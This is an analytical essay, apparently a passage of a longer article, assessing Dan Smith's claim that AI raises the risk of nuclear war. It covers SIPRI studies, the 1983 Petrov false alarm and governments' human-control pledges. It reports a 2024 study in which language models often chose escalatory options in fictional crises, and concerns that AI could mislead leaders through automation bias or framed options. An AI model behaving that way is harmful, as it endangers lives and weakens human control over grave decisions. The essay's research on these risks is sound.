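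The paper recommended that governments first agree on a realistic picture of the risks, then disclose more about their military AI and work together on AI safety, and finally discuss concrete limits. Early-warning systems, for example, should use more than one type of sensor and different pattern-recognition algorithms, and trained people should verify what the systems report. The paper also suggested that states might agree to ban the full automation of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect attacks and to order or withhold nuclear use. It acknowledged that nobody could verify such a ban without inspecting the code, which no nuclear-armed state was likely to allow. By June 2025, just over half of the nuclear-armed states had declared that they would keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but others cannot check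 these promises.

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues forecast that the latest advances in machine learning and autonomy would take many years, "if not decades", to become actual military capabilities. But within five years, SIPRI researchers were writing about AI targeting software in Gaza and AI-enabled drones in Ukraine.

### The papers of 2024 and 2025

The 2020 report had covered only narrow AI, meaning programs built for particular tasks. In a September background paper for SIPRI (2024), Vladislav Chernavskikh also covered general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. He distinguished rule-based AI from machine learning, which people often conflate in this debate. Rule-based AI follows instructions written by its developers. The United States and the Soviet Union both used it in nuclear command systems during the cold war, and early-warning systems still use it to detect missile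 launches and calculate their trajectories. It is predictable but adapts poorly to new situations. Machine learning finds statistical patterns in data, which makes it more flexible but harder to check. It is therefore true that AI is already in nuclear systems, but this refers to rule-based AI and is little evidence about machine learning.

Chernavskikh found that all nine nuclear-armed states were interested in advanced AI for their armed forces. Direct evidence about its nuclear uses was scarce, so he looked for clues in related programmes. India was planning 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, and Russia was reportedly developing an AI control capability for its S-500 air-defence system. He expected unreliable outputs, cyberattacks, inadequate hardware and a lack of good data to slow adoption. The lack of data is probably worst in early warning, because no one has recordings of a real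 nuclear missile attack to train a system on.

In June 2025 Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argued in another paper for SIPRI that AI can raise nuclear risk even if all states keep it out of their nuclear systems. Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, such as the US early-warning satellites that detect both conventional and nuclear attacks. If a state used AI to mount a cyberattack on such a satellite for purely conventional purposes, its opponent might still conclude that the attack was meant to blind its nuclear forces.

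They also worried about the use of AI to support decisions in a crisis. In their view, AI is good at predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but much worse at inferring what an enemy leader intends, which matters more when leaders are deciding whether to escalate. They cited a 2024 study in which large language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. That study is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. The worry about automation bias does not depend on the study, and if anything it grows as the systems improve, because people have better reasons to trust them. The danger is greater for Russia and the United States, which keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, so their leaders would have little time to question a misleading assessment. Leaders in China and India, which still keep most warheads off their launchers,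 would have longer.

Chernavskikh and Palayer were also concerned that autonomy in conventional weapons could make an opponent's nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. They expected large and varied arsenals to stay fairly safe in the near term, and smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to become more vulnerable. They thought fear of advanced US conventional weapons was probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. They also pointed out that Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. None of these attacks led to nuclear use.

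The paper left open whether AI creates new nuclear risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation. Three months earlier, SIPRI (2025) had found few government initiatives specifically on AI in nuclear forces. SIPRI published its fuller proposals in October, after Smith had left, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

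### Smith's own part

Smith publicised the subject, chaired discussions of it and signed the preface to the 2020 report, but he did not write any of these studies. On 3 October 2019 he moderated the opening panel of the Stockholm Security Conference, whose theme was conflict and technology. According to SIPRI's *Stockholm Security Conference opens* (2019), he asked whether people working in separate fields could come together on these issues, and ended by predicting that they would eventually stop saying "this is really complex". Neither remark was specifically about AI. It was Jan Eliasson, the chair of SIPRI's board, who mentioned autonomous weapons.

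In February 2020 Smith and Sibylle Bauer, SIPRI's director of studies for armament and disarmament, chaired a roundtable on AI and strategic stability at the Munich Security Conference. Participants discussed whether AI would help weaker nuclear powers catch up or stronger ones dominate, and whether it could reduce the risk of accidental nuclear use. In its account, SIPRI does not attribute any of these points to Smith. Smith also gave opening and closing remarks at the World Emerging Security Forum in Seoul on 5 December 2024, where AI's connection with weapons of mass destruction was a major topic. SIPRI (2024) reported that he joined discussions of geopolitics, emerging technology and the competition for resources, but did not quote him.

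In his preface of June 2020, Smith began with the rise of China, Russia's renewed claim to great-power status, American disenchantment with international institutions and the decay of arms control, before turning to technology. He listed AI as one of six fields, along with robotics, quantum technology, nanotechnology, biotechnology and digital fabrication. He wrote that it was not yet fully clear how states would use them, but that it was "beyond dispute" that nuclear-armed states would try to use them for national security. He did not write in the preface that AI made nuclear war more likely, though he did in his 2025 Yearbook introduction.

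## The 2025 argument that AI raises the risk of nuclear war

Smith made his case about AI in a three-page section on the new arms race in his last Yearbook introduction. Only one paragraph is devoted to AI, so the reasoning is compressed and leaves out some of the steps between faster computers and a more likely war.

### The argument in the Yearbook

Smith expected a qualitative arms race, and two of the technologies in it could weaken second-strike capability. Sensors that use quantum effects might make missile submarines easier to find, and missile defence could shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike and are launched in retaliation. A country with an effective shield would no longer fear retaliation, and its rivals would invest in ways around it. Earlier US administrations had justified missile defence mainly by the threat from smaller adversaries such as North Korea and Iran,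 but in January 2025 Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, against any foreign aerial attack.

Smith argued that AI matters in this race because it can process huge amounts of data quickly. That could help inspectors check whether states are complying with a treaty. But the new technologies also speed up decisions in a crisis, which creates a risk of war through miscommunication, misunderstanding or a technical accident. Smith made his claim about AI conditional, writing that the "careless adoption of AI could significantly increase nuclear risk". SIPRI stated more firmly in its press release that there is a higher risk as AI and other technologies speed up decisions.

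Smith concentrated on inadvertent nuclear war because he saw no credible circumstances in which starting a nuclear war would be rational, even for a country losing a conventional one. Not all governments plan on that assumption. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that scenarios for nuclear use often begin with a conventional war going badly. Deliberate use is therefore also a danger, even if it would be irrational.

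Smith concluded that numerical limits would no longer be enough. This is right for AI but less clearly right for missile defence, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited for three decades by capping the number of interceptors and launchers.

The step about submarines is the most speculative. Smith cites an article in *Popular Mechanics* on quantum detection, and he wrote only that such sensors "could" make submarines less difficult to find. Horowitz shares the naval specialists' doubts about a related threat, underwater drones that use AI, and adds that the drones have little room for batteries and sensors. On land, an attacker who finds a mobile missile launcher must also pass on its position and get a weapon there before it moves, and must do this for nearly all the launchers at once.

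### Whether AI leaves less time

Processing data faster does not in itself shorten the time for a decision. A missile's flight time is the same whatever software the defender uses, so a system that recognises a launch a minute earlier gives leaders an extra minute. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could leave more time to de-escalate. Horowitz agrees, and adds that leaders with more time may rely less on snap judgement.

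Smith's argument therefore needs another premise, and later work offers at least two. One comes from Horowitz, who describes how AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision. They might then adopt riskier nuclear launch policies in advance, such as launching as soon as sensors report an attack, or giving junior commanders authority to launch. This seems to me the best support for Smith, because it holds even if no state puts AI into its nuclear systems.

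The other premise concerns new weapons. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter W. Singer, who writes on war and technology, argues that AI-enabled guidance lets hypersonic gliders manoeuvre around sensors and defences. He thinks they could cut decision time from about 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That is probably too pessimistic for a country with early-warning satellites, which can detect the booster rocket's heat at launch. Such a country would still know that something was coming but have less time to work out where it was going.

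Horowitz's theory connects Smith's points about submarines and speed. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. Anything that makes submarines or mobile missiles look vulnerable could therefore lead states to rush AI into service, as Boulanin and colleagues feared in 2020. The theory does not easily explain why the United States and Russia, which have large and varied arsenals, still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. Horowitz also acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, because its use in nuclear forces is still too new.

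### The Petrov case

Smith's main example is a false alarm in September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Tension was high because Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Petrov was supposed to pass a warning of attack up the chain of command.

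Petrov doubted the warning because an attack with just five missiles seemed illogical. It would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with most of its arsenal. He also did not fully trust the early-warning software, which, according to Messmer, was new and relatively untested. So he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov was officially reprimanded for not following protocol.

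Smith wrote that Petrov's doubt saved humanity from nuclear catastrophe, but conceded that nobody can be certain what Petrov's superiors would have done. They might have checked other sensors and waited. He asked whether "future Petrovs and their superiors" would have the time and opportunity to decide, and whether they would be part of the process at all.

A hypothetical example shows why doubting an alarm is so valuable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Over a million days, there would be about 10 real attacks, nearly all detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would therefore be genuine, even though the system almost never misses an attack.

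The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| Better software | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

Better software helps a lot, but about ten alarms in eleven would still be false. Alarms would also fall from roughly one every three years to one every 27, so an officer might never see one in a whole career, or might find it hard to doubt the first. An alarm deserves to be taken much more seriously in a severe crisis, which is also when a mistake is most likely to lead to war.

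A second system helps most if it fails for different reasons. On an ordinary day in this example, if two fully independent systems both raised the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 91 per cent. If both had learned from the same simulated data, they might make the same mistake, and the second alarm would add little. Waiting for a second system is also less of a risk for a country that is sure its submarines would survive an attack than for one that fears losing them.

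The 1983 false alarm does not show that machine learning is dangerous, because the warning system did not use it, and a better system might never have raised the alarm. But Messmer points out that patterns learned in peacetime may not hold in a crisis. An operator also can't easily see why a neural network has reached its conclusion, whereas Petrov could at least ask whether an attack with five missiles made sense.

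### Whether a human in the process is enough

Singer disputes the idea that a machine would launch nuclear weapons, although AI Frontiers' title for his article sounds like a rejection of Smith's argument. He argues that political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that armed forces want AI for finding moving targets, not for striking the large, mostly pre-selected targets of a nuclear war. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though published requests are weak evidence about the most secret part of China's forces. He takes seriously the dangers of arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times, which are close to those Smith describes.

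Singer may be too sure that no government would delegate a launch. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence, describes a motive for doing so. Nuclear threats often lack credibility because carrying them out would also do great harm to the country making them, and a leader who hands the decision to a computer can threaten more convincingly. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that automated part of the launch process. According to Horowitz's summary of most accounts, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. People would still have made the final decision, and experts disagree about whether the system was ever fully deployed.

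Smith's question implies that a person with enough time would be a good safeguard. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin doubt this in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching or recommending anything, by flooding leaders with information that may be false, ambiguous or out of context.

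Slovic and Lin's evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information does not ensure that people give mass death its proper weight, and that the options offered affect the choice.

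The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public answering a survey, not leaders under attack. It also concerned a deliberate strike, whereas Petrov had to judge whether an alarm was real. But its results are still a good reason not to treat human control as sufficient. An AI system that drafts the options could influence the outcome even if a president makes every decision.

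### The red line and the "doomsday" quotation

Smith went further in an interview than he had in the Yearbook. In *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), published by the German broadcaster DW on 16 June, he proposed a "red line" that "the decision on nuclear launch cannot be made by artificial intelligence". He thought probably all political and military leaders would agree. He then asked who would play Petrov's part in a world of AI.

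The red line would not resolve that question. Petrov judged whether a warning was real and never had the power to launch anything. A government could completely automate his job and let the president decide on the basis of a false alarm without crossing the red line.

Many news reports instead quoted Smith as saying that if humans ever fully handed the launch decision to AI, "we'd be approaching true doomsday scenarios". NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* (2025) attributed the quotation to the Yearbook introduction on 18 June, as did Mukherjee (2025) in the Indian outlet NewsX that day. Madhyamam's *AI-controlled nuclear launch systems could lead to doomsday, warns Global Peace Institute* made the same attribution. On 20 June, Cooper (2025), in *Scientists issue stark warning over AI nuke systems as WW3 fears intensify*, combined the quotation with sentences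 that do appear in the introduction.

The line does not appear in the chapter SIPRI published, its press release or the DW interview. Neither does a second quotation in the NDTV and LADbible reports, about "warning signs" of an arms race at an unstable moment for geopolitics. The origin of both is unclear. Smith may have said something similar to another reporter, possibly in translation, and the sentiment is compatible with his red line, but the introduction is not a valid source for it. The misattribution also changes his argument, because the introduction is about people having too little time to think and does not discuss handing the launch decision to a machine.

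### Where governments stand

In November 2024, before Smith's interview, Biden and Xi made the most important statement on the red line, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao calls this a clear red line in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. Singer dismisses it as an easy promise, since neither leader would have considered giving up that control. But Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China would have to disagree openly with Russia.

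Two months earlier, about 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China had not.

Commitments to human control of nuclear weapons differ in whether they cover the kind of judgment Petrov made, that a missile warning was false. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, which should include judging whether a warning is real. In October 2025 SIPRI found that states endorse human control but don't agree on what it means.

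In May 2026 Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that Trump and Xi could reaffirm the 2024 commitment and discuss how to handle AI errors. Their Washington summit in September made more progress on AI errors. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report on these results, mentions no pledge about nuclear launch decisions. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

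Lora Saalman and Fei Su write in SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) that trade officials and company executives were much more prominent at the 2026 summits than at Biden's meetings with Xi, and they think this helped the leaders discuss more concrete mechanisms. An incident channel could be useful in a crisis. Shortly before the summit, a group of US and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

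As of November 2026, governments had found it relatively easy to disavow nuclear launches by AI but had not formally committed to renouncing them, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The rapid progress of AI is not a good reason to delay an agreement. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement made now to remain relevant for years.

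### Smith's remedies

Smith proposed modest steps to address nuclear risk in general, such as hotlines, no-first-use pledges and nuclear-weapon-free zones, but the introduction contains no remedy specific to AI. He hoped informed citizens would add to the pressure on the three great powers to cut their arsenals.

Of the measures on Smith's list, hotlines fit his argument best, because a leader who doubts an alarm can ask the other side about it. A no-first-use pledge would do little against a false alarm, since a leader who believes missiles are already on the way would regard a launch as retaliation. Nuclear-weapon-free zones would not much help an officer in Petrov's position either. The most direct way to give such an officer more time would be to take missiles off high alert, or at least to rule out launching on a warning alone, but neither is on the list. Horowitz suggests a measure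 closer to the AI problem, an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the cold war agreement on incidents at sea.

Since leaving SIPRI, Smith seems to have turned mostly to other subjects. His profile at 38 North, a website about North Korea, lists his current interests as mediation, ecological security, the crisis in the world order and the regional politics of the Middle East and Northeast Asia. It does not list AI, although his UNIDIR profile mentions the new arms race. The 2025 introduction and the DW interview still appear to be his fullest public statements on AI and nuclear war.
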